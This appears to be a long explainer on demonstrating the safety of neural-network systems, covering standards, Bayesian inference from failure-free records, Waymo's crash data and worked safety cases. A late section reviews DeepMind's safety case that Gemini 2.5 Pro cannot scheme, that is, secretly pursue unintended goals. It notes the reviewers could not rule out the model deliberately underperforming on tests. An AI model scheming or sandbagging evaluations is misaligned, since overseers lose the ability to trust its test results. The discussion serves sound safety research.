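IEC 61508 sets target failure rates for safety functions, but its software part relies on documented development methods. In a mailing-list reply to Chambers, the system-safety specialist Peter Ladkin counts more than 50 documentation requirements for conforming code. He reports that many people who see no way for a deep network to meet them are working on a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, which will describe how critical systems may use "encapsulated" networks. "Encapsulated" seems to mean that conventional components contain the network's errors, much like the independent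 checks described earlier.

That document is also unfinished. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it as a draft in June 2026. One appendix will cover how to classify and qualify AI tools, the same problem an airline faces with a maintenance assistant.

The car industry uses separate standards for two causes of false obstacle reports. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as the communication fault in Tesla's cars. ISO 21448 covers cases in which every part works as designed but the function is inadequate, as when the system misclassifies a camera image of a shadow as a pedestrian and the car brakes. Under ISO 21448, developers look for conditions that trigger such errors, improve the system, and then gather evidence that dangerous conditions they haven't found are rare enough. That last step is difficult for the same reason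 as any test for rare failures.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. Under UL 4600, by contrast, the developer writes a structured argument that the product is safe, and independent assessors look for gaps in it. The standard does not prescribe one development process or a maximum error rate. Bezzecchi and colleagues list UL 4600 among the documents that influenced the draft aviation standard.

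US medical regulation can treat a device as safe enough even if it sometimes causes harm, provided that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Under this test, a diagnostic assistant that occasionally invents a finding could still qualify if doctors using it did better overall. The Food and Drug Administration's outside advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024 and considered hallucination among its risks. Aviation regulators have traditionally not let a system's safety benefits offset its risks, so EASA's proposal on net safety benefit would be a significant change.

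The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and perform consistently throughout their life. Suppliers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and Article 9 requires them to reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no maximum rate of false outputs, because a figure suitable for sorting job applications would be meaningless for a medical scanner.

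An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Some companies have sought assessments early. Computer & Automation's *How legally compliant is AI in maintenance?* reports that the inspection of Lufthansa Industry Solutions' maintenance assistant was meant to ensure that the assistant complies with the Act. Once the duties apply, a supplier of a high-risk system could declare that one answer in 200 contains an unsupported claim and still comply, if that accuracy is appropriate for the intended use and the remaining risk is acceptable.

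## What operating experience adds to the evidence

Once a system is in service, its use produces evidence that no applicant could have had before approval. Users encounter real conditions as often as those conditions actually occur, and a large fleet can log more hours in a month than a test programme does in years. But predicting future performance from this record requires assumptions, and some of them fail when developers keep changing the software.

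### What a clean record predicts

The zero-failure formula turns a failure-free record into an upper limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked more directly how likely a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without a failure is to run for another *t* hours without one.

They assume that failures occur at random at an unknown constant rate λ, so the system survives *t* hours with probability exp(−λ*t*). They also need a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. Theirs is flat, which means that every positive failure rate is equally plausible at the start. After *t*₀ clean hours, Bayes' theorem gives each rate a weight of *t*₀ exp(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

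P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 99% chance of running another 10 without one, a 50% chance of another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million.

The flat prior is pessimistic, because it treats a failure every second as no less plausible than a failure every century. Littlewood and Strigini call it rather unrealistic and also try more optimistic ones. Suppose an assessor has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants even odds that it will run for a million. In one of their examples, the assessor must have put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46% before the test, and in another at almost 50%, so the test raised the estimate only slightly in both cases.

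Even a whole fleet's operating record can be too short to show that a system meets the strictest targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years. Those figures imply roughly 100 million flight hours. If the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, the zero-failure formula would only support a claim of at most three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target rate.

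### Conservative Bayesian inference

The prior strongly affects the result when failures are rare, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and gives a lower bound that no vehicle's failure rate could fall below, since a tyre can always burst. Infinitely many priors fit these two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

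For a clean record, the worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε. It puts all the doubt just above *p*, the rate the assessor hopes to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After *n* clean miles, the assessor's confidence *c* that the rate is at most *p* satisfies, very nearly,

*c*/(1 − *c*) = θ/(1 − θ) · exp(*n*(*p* − ε)).

Zhao and colleagues apply this to deaths per mile in driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that the car does no worse. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

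It is hard to justify being 90% sure of a hundredfold improvement before any road use. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, from the history of similar systems, and from a simple, separately verified subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop. The figure of 69 million miles depends on that 90%, so nobody can defend the mileage without defending the confidence. The method also never supports a rate below ε, however long the clean record, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in a lower rate.

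A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. With the same 90% starting confidence, supporting a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion if one person dies. The starting confidence might rest entirely on the car being so safe that a death would be almost inexplicable. Under that worst-case prior, a death is strong evidence that the car isn't that safe.

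All of this treats each mile as independent of the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and finds, surprisingly, that a few failures can help, because confidence can then eventually approach certainty. One plausible reason is that, if successes may come in long streaks, a record with no failures could reflect either a reliable system or one such streak.

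### Letting early use earn wider use

Developers usually put a few vehicles on the road, watch them, and add more if nothing goes wrong, rather than wait for hundreds of millions of miles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes an argument by Bishop and colleagues that this practice is inevitable because safety claims made before wide use have a real chance of being wrong. They call it "confidence bootstrapping". Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference to predict failure-free operation for a limited period ahead. Developers keep exposure small while there is little evidence and increase it as the predictions improve.

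Under the even-odds formula, a stage one tenth as long as the clean record so far has a 91% chance of passing without a failure. Starting from 1,000 hours, 73 such stages bring the record to a million hours, but the chance of getting through all 73 is only 0.1%, the same as for attempting the million hours in one go. A well-founded prior would improve these odds. Staging mainly limits how many people are exposed when the failure occurs, provided that someone notices it and stops the expansion.

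An airline could first run the approach camera with its warnings switched off and compare its reports with what was on the runway. This would let the airline count phantoms without distracting pilots. It could then turn on the warnings at a few airports in daylight and expand from there. It should decide in advance how many phantoms will halt the expansion, because a team that has just had a failure will be tempted to call it bad luck.

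### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars probably have the largest public record of any safety-critical system that depends on neural networks. In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles such a record would need to demonstrate safety. The table gives their results at 95% confidence. The last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

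| Outcome | Miles without any such event, to match human drivers | Miles to show a rate 20% below that of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars were safe. They recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators revise as evidence arrives.

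Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the required 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This does not settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million figure assumes there are none. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The Waymo car was not at fault, but the death still counts because the human statistics also include blameless drivers. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes and does not publish a comparison.

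It does for less severe outcomes. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that US regulators require of every operator of automated vehicles. For comparison, it uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for human drivers in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

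| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The choice of comparison matters more than chance, which can't explain gaps this large. Waymo raises its injury-crash figure for human drivers because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion still holds.

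The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample.

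The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, although 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Its cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo answers the second point well by saying that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

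The data show that on surface streets in these cities, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average human driver. They are not enough to determine the fatality rate, the risk on freeways, or how the cars would do in snow, which these cities rarely get.

### What crash figures miss

A crash rate measures how the whole car performs in traffic, and a hallucination affects the rate only if it leads to a crash. The most relevant figures are for rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes for nothing is likely to be hit from behind. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 48% below the human rate for rear-end crashes and 96% below it for crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Smart Cities Dive reports that in the IIHS study, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by people. Phantom braking evidently does not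 make rear-end crashes more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but these figures cannot show how often the cars brake for objects that aren't there.

Driver complaints can reveal failures that don't appear in crash figures. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners complained, over nine months, that their cars had braked suddenly for no visible reason while driver assistance was on. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries. Fewer than one owner in 1,000 had complained, but complaints are a poor measure of the true rate, because many drivers whose cars brake this way press the accelerator and forget about it.

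Waymo's cars had a different kind of failure around school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children cross. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district's bus cameras recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software. Some of the Austin cases happened after an earlier update that the company had expected to fix the problem.

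No child was hurt, so none of these cases appeared in the crash statistics, which looked excellent throughout. By then Waymo had driven many millions of miles on public roads and far more in simulation. Somebody outside the company discovered the misjudgement because they had a camera in the right place and a reason to look at the recordings. An airline would need a similar independent check on the approach camera, such as comparing the camera's reports with the airport's own record of vehicle movements.

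### Errors that leave no trace

Errors in text leave even fewer signs than errors in driving. In the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, nearly 8% of the records contained a harmful AI output, but none of these outputs led to a known injury. A system that records only injuries would have missed them all. They were found only because people went back and read the records.

Sometimes the data needed to check a system's output no longer exists. The medical transcription tool built on Whisper erased its recordings, so a clinic that used it for years could not establish how many sentences the tool had invented. A long period without complaints would then be very weak evidence that the tool was accurate. The maintenance assistant could also go a long time without complaints if engineers ignored its bad suggestions without reporting them, or if a needless repair step wasted an hour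 and no one asked where it came from.

Differences in reporting can also distort comparisons with human drivers. Operators of automated vehicles must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, whereas Waymo cites a federal estimate that 60% of human drivers' property-damage crashes go unreported. Comparing raw counts would therefore be biased against automated vehicles, so the IIHS researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% qualified: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving its former competitor Cruise, and 20 involving Zoox and other companies (Carrier Management, 2026). Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for the other companies. Reading every narrative by hand will not be practical for much larger fleets, and IIHS wants a standard national system for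 reporting both crashes and miles.

### Updates and new surroundings

A service record applies only to the software version that produced it. Tesla's 2021 recall over false collision warnings followed a software update, and the earlier version's record could not have predicted the fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited damage, so the only direct reassurance after each fix is another long run without failures. They also report evidence that some large programs reach a plateau, where the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

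Discarding the whole record after every update would be wasteful, however, if the new version is very probably no worse than the old. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many clean miles the new version must drive, given how certain the assessor is that it is no worse. If the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles from their earlier example, an assessor who is completely certain needs no further miles. At 99% certainty, the new version must drive about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% about 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed.

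The assessor needs more miles for the new version, even with more evidence than before, because the starting belief is weaker. For the old version, the assessor started with 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. For the new one, the assessor believes only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If engineers can justify the original confidence for the new version directly, they should do that instead. The same calculation applies when an unchanged system moves to a new city, or when an airline extends the approach camera to airports with unfamiliar markings.

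Waymo pools all its software versions in its crash comparison because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. The pooled figure is a fair measure of what the company's cars have done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo relies on a separate approval process for each release. The steady results across many versions suggest that this process works, though that is a claim about the company, not about any one network.

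Regulators differ in how closely they review updates. American car makers certify their own vehicles and can change the software without prior approval, though NHTSA can demand a recall afterwards. Aviation authorities class each design change as minor or major and examine major ones more closely. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them, and changes that follow it need no new application. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but similarly exempts changes that the supplier planned and had assessed at the outset.

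These arrangements depend on the operator knowing when the software changes. An airline that rents a language model over the internet may not know this unless its contract fixes the version. A revised manual also changes the assistant's answers, even if the model stays the same.

### What operators need to record

Crash reports and complaints are too coarse for counting hallucinations. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", an assessor can't tell this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously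 can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

They recommend logging every decision with the software version, inputs and operating conditions, so that someone can later determine what the right decision would have been. The table adapts this to the two aviation examples.

| What to record | Approach camera | Maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Approaches flown, hours switched on | Questions answered and refused |
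| Version and conditions | Network version, airport, light, weather | Model version, manual revision, aircraft type |
| Input | Images before and after each report | The question and the passages retrieved |
| Output | All boxes and scores, including those below the threshold | The full answer, including any text a filter removed |
| What people did | Landed or climbed away | Followed, changed or ignored the answer |
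| Later verdict | Object present or absent | Each claim supported or unsupported |

Judging whether the system was right is the hard part, particularly after an intervention. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and warn that the answer depends on the model the analysts use. Phantom obstacles on a runway are easier to judge, because the object was either there or not, whatever the pilots did next. Analysts can usually tell which from radar, the transponders on airport vehicles and a second look at the images.

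Nobody can review every output, and those users report are not a fair sample. An airline can estimate how many errors users miss by having engineers check random answers. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers in a year and users report 20 invented steps. If engineers check 3,000 random answers and find six with invented steps, the likely total is about 200, and users reported only one in ten. Because the check found only six, the true total could be from about 70 to 440, and the airline would need a larger check to narrow that range.

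## Combining the evidence into one safety case: a worked example

No test, proof, monitor or service record can support a claim of a very low failure rate on its own, so applicants combine them. They usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "the aircraft very rarely acts on a false obstacle report". Developers divide it into narrower claims until a test result, a proof or a record can support each one directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual notation, in which the argument is a tree with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Boxes beside the claims state the context and the assumptions, for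 example that the runway is paved and the approach takes place in daylight. If an assumption is false, the claims that depend on it are no longer supported.

Some methods also record doubts. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Assurance 2.0, in which a "defeater" is a reason a claim may be false or its evidence too weak. Developers must either resolve each defeater or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. For the obstacle detector, a defeater might be that low sun could mislead the camera and the monitor at the same time.

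### How AMLAS builds the argument for a network

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method for assuring the safety of learned components. AMLAS has six stages, each with a template argument that developers complete with details of their own system. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian detector that controls a car's emergency brakes.

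Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with an imaginary stop-sign detector. Developers first work out which of the car's safety requirements apply to the network. Here, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and the probability of reporting a nonexistent sign must be below 1% per frame. At ten frames a second, even this limit would allow about one false sign every ten seconds, so the car is safe only if other software waits until the network has reported a sign in several frames.

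Next, developers turn these requirements into a measurable score. The example uses mean average precision, a common score that accounts for missed objects, false detections and misplaced boxes, and requires it to stay at or above 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. A detector could reach that score and still report too many signs that aren't there, so Paterson and colleagues also require developers to show that it meets the original limits.

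The data stage covers relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. The example's images come from Germany, so developers remove signs that British roads don't have. Too few of the images show heavy rain, so they also add synthetic ones. During training, developers log their design choices and pick the network with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. They then verify it on separate data that deliberately contain many hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog, so the error rate in these tests is not an estimate of the error rate in service. In the last stage, developers repeat the tests on the car's own computer and plan how to monitor the network in use.

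AMLAS produces the part of the safety case about the network, so the argument about the rest of the system has to come from elsewhere. For instance, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including one for a safety monitor around a learned component.

### A case for the obstacle detector

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an aircraft climbs away automatically when its camera system reports an obstacle on the runway. EASA would not yet accept a network in this role if a false report could be hazardous or catastrophic, but the example shows what the safety case would require.

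The network reports a phantom on one approach in 10,000. A runtime monitor examines each report and misses one phantom in 100. An infrared camera then looks for the same obstacle, and this check passes one in 1,000 of the phantoms that the monitor missed. If the failures are independent, the probability that the aircraft acts on a phantom is

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

per approach. With one approach every two flight hours, that is one unnecessary climb in two billion hours, which would satisfy even the target for catastrophic failures.

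The safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The network rarely reports phantoms | Tests on recorded approaches | The recordings may contain too little wet tarmac |
| The monitor catches nearly all phantoms | Real and injected phantoms | Injected phantoms may be easier to catch |
| The infrared check rejects nearly all the rest | Design analysis, injected phantoms | Both cameras look at the same scene |
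| No common condition defeats all three | Analysis of weather, sunlight, power and software | Somebody may have overlooked a condition |
| The checks rarely reject real obstacles | Staged approaches to occupied runways | Staged obstacles may be unusually easy to see |

The last claim is necessary because every check that removes phantoms can also remove real obstacles. If the monitor and the infrared check each wrongly reject 1% of true reports, the system suppresses about 2% of the real obstacles that the network found.

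Now suppose that, on one approach in 10 million, sunlight reflects off a wet runway in a way that misleads the network, the monitor and the infrared check together. The total probability becomes

1/1,000,000,000 + 1/10,000,000,

or about one in 9.9 million approaches. That is one unnecessary climb in about 20 million flight hours. It would meet the usual target for hazardous failures but miss the target for catastrophic ones by a factor of 50.

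Making the network ten times better would reduce this total by less than 1%, while halving the frequency of the glare would reduce it by almost half. The developers should therefore focus on the glare, for example by excluding certain sun angles from the operational design domain or by replacing the infrared camera with radar.

Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, finds a related pattern in a model of driverless cars. In this model, a car meets roughly 1.5 million road hazards in 9,100 hours of driving. If its safety monitor fails on one in a million of the hazards the car correctly recognised, the probability of an accident over that time is about 80%. Perception failures also mattered, but monitor failures had the largest effect of the factors Popov varied.

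### The evidence that each number needs

The zero-failure formula gives the number of cases needed to support each rate with 95% confidence, provided that no failures occur.

| Claim | Failure-free cases needed | Approaches needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| The network reports a phantom on at most 1 approach in 10,000 | 30,000 approaches | 30,000 |
| The monitor misses at most 1 phantom in 100 | 300 phantoms | 3 million |
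| The infrared check passes at most 1 in 1,000 phantoms that the monitor missed | 3,000 such phantoms | 3 billion |

A phantom gets past the monitor only once in a million approaches, so an airline with 1,000 landings a day would need about 8,200 years to collect 3,000 of them. Improving the network makes it harder to collect evidence about the monitor and the infrared check. If the network reported phantoms ten times less often, the airline would need ten times as many approaches.

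Confidence in the product may also be only 85%, because it depends on all three statements and each, at 95% confidence, has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To reach 95% for all three together, the developers would need about 41,000 approaches, 410 phantoms and 4,100 phantoms that the monitor missed.

Developers can multiply the rates even if the failures are related, as long as they measure the monitor on the network's real phantoms and the infrared check on the real phantoms that the monitor missed. With the glare included, about one in eleven of those missed phantoms would come from glare, and the infrared check would pass about 9% of all the missed phantoms instead of 0.1%. The calculation assumes independence if developers instead use an infrared rate measured on other, easier cases.

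Real operation would probably reveal the glare long before the 3 billion approaches were complete, since 30 million approaches have a 95% chance of including it at least once. But the airline would take 82 years to fly that many. Developers could estimate how often the glare occurs sooner, from weather records, runway directions and the position of the sun, but only if they already suspected glare.

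*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how an independence assumption can be useful without serving as evidence. Its example is a network that looks for "No Entry" signs in front of a taxiing aircraft. The safety analysis allows the system to miss at most two signs in 10,000. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

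Pai assumes the images are independent and derives a requirement that the network miss the sign in at most 10% of images. Under that assumption, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. But successive images look alike, so in the worst case the network would find a given sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system would miss one sign in ten.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and concludes that assuming independence can help to set the requirements but not to verify them. Developers therefore also have to test the whole system on real image sequences. That would take about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, provided the system missed none.

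### Injected faults and simulation

Waiting for 3 billion approaches is infeasible, so developers can insert phantoms (false obstacle reports) into recordings of approaches to empty runways and count how many get past the monitor and the infrared check. A computer could process 3,000 such cases in hours.

The result applies to real phantoms only if the injected ones resemble them. Suppose the developers insert false reports at random moments in ordinary recordings. The infrared camera has a clear view at most of these moments, so the check rejects nearly all the false reports. Real phantoms are more common when the light is poor or the runway is wet, and the infrared camera may also be less reliable then. The experiment would measure how well the check works in ordinary conditions, but the safety case depends on how well it works in conditions where the network and the monitor have already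 failed.

Simulation can include those conditions because developers can place the sun and the water where they like, but the simulator must reproduce how the reflection looks to both cameras. If it models glare correctly for the ordinary camera but omits it from the infrared image, the infrared check will appear to work perfectly. Popov criticises similar assumptions in the scenario tests that regulators are adopting for driverless cars. These tests rest on the assumption that success in difficult scenarios is enough to show safety, and it is unclear how assessors should allow for faults in the simulator.

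A few real failures can help check the artificial ones. If the monitor catches 99% of injected phantoms but only 25 of the first 30 real ones, the injected phantoms are too easy. A similar catch rate on real phantoms would be weaker evidence that the injected ones are hard enough, because 30 real phantoms are too few to confirm a miss rate of 1%. Staged deployment would supply more real cases while few aircraft depend on the system.

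### The maintenance assistant

The argument for the maintenance assistant has to differ from the detector's, partly because AMLAS was not written for language models. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with networks such as image classifiers. Bena and colleagues add that many properties of language-model applications depend on the task and have no precise definition or common measure.

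An airline could still base the safety case on checks outside the model. The library contains only current manuals, a program compares every step with its source, and an engineer works from the official page and signs for the job. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the assistant invents a step in one answer out of 200, the source check misses one in 20 of these, and the engineer follows half of the steps it misses. An engineer would then act on an invented step once in 8,000 answers, or about 12 times a year if the assistant gives 100,000 answers a year.

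The airline therefore can't claim that invented steps never reach an aircraft. It could claim that repairs are at least as reliable with the assistant as with the manual alone, and that a second engineer inspects any job where a mistake could be dangerous. To support the first claim, the airline would need a trial in which some engineers use the assistant and others use only the manual. The trial would have to be large, because faulty repairs are rare in both groups.

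The figures for the checks are at least modest enough to test. Testing them would require about 600 answers without an invented step, 60 invented steps that the source check catches, and five that it misses but engineers reject. Finding those five would take about 20,000 answers, and someone would have to compare every answer with the manual. At five minutes each, that is about a year's work for one engineer.

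A medical study had the same shortage of failures. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compares an automatic checker of clinical answers with the judgement of three physicians. The researchers chose situations likely to produce unsafe answers, yet the physicians found only six to eight among the 66 they could judge. The checker caught seven of the eight. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be as high as 47% at 95% confidence. It also flagged about four safe answers for every unsafe one it caught.

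### A published safety case for a language model

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, rather than hallucination. It is still a useful example because a team of six outside reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, spent about four person-months examining it and published their findings.

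DeepMind's top claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. It argues that causing such harm would require both "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of its own circumstances, and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers praised DeepMind for openly stating its argument and some of its own doubts, but they found gaps in both steps. DeepMind supports the need for stealth partly by claiming that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis behind this claim, and they offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty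 software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss fell below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage shows that a single ordinary mistake can cause such harm without stealth.

For the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the dangerous abilities in actual use. DeepMind also did not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed.

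Other parts of the case were too vague to assess. DeepMind did not define severe harm or describe the system around the model, such as its tools, memory and safeguards. It listed doubts but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google. They also could not tell whether the safety case had influenced any decision to release the model.

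They also could not tell whether the case covered harm from mistakes. Even a complete proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme would not rule out such harm, because a model could invent a setting, install it on millions of computers and cause an outage like CrowdStrike's without scheming.

### Criticisms and replies

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside reviewers who try to show that the system is unsafe. They also suggest that each reviewer form an opinion before reading the developer's assessment or hearing from colleagues. Some companies already use outside assessors. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Einride, a Swedish maker of driverless trucks, combines learned driving with an independent conventional safety layer and has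 a documented safety case. Einride's *Independently assessing the safety case for our autonomous trucks* describes an audit by experts from the research institute RISE. Einride engaged the assessors itself, so a regulator might still want to appoint its own.

Automatic review would be cheaper, but it can introduce its own hallucinations. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reviewed the safety case of a drug-infusion pump and wrongly flagged a claim as having no evidence. The claim had the same label as another that did lack evidence, which seems to have caused the error. A newer model might not make this mistake, but a person would still have to check its findings.

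Another criticism is that the numbers are more precise than the evidence justifies. The obstacle detector's "one in a billion" looks like a measurement but depends on an untested assumption about shared failures. Averages can also mislead. Popov shows that a car's predicted accident rate can rise after a period without accidents if the car has begun to drive more often in conditions where it has had little testing. Barrett and colleagues graded evidence as strong, moderate or weak instead of giving point estimates, because the inputs would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap.

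Without numbers, however, nobody could see that the glare matters a hundred times more than all the independent failures together. A reasonable compromise is to use the numbers to identify which assumptions matter most, and to present the total as a consequence of those assumptions rather than a prediction.

The most serious criticism is that a safety case can look complete when it isn't. Templates make this more likely, because developers can attach a document to every box without asking whether the template leaves anything out. Werner notes that a description of operating conditions is complete only if it omits nothing relevant to safety, and no template can guarantee that. Barrett and colleagues warn against treating a safety case as a compliance document instead of a way to understand the risks.

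They recommend writing a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Whoever writes one for the obstacle detector would have to explain how the aircraft could act on a phantom despite the monitor and the infrared check. The easiest explanation is a condition that misleads the detector and both safeguards at once, so the writer would have a reason to look for the glare.
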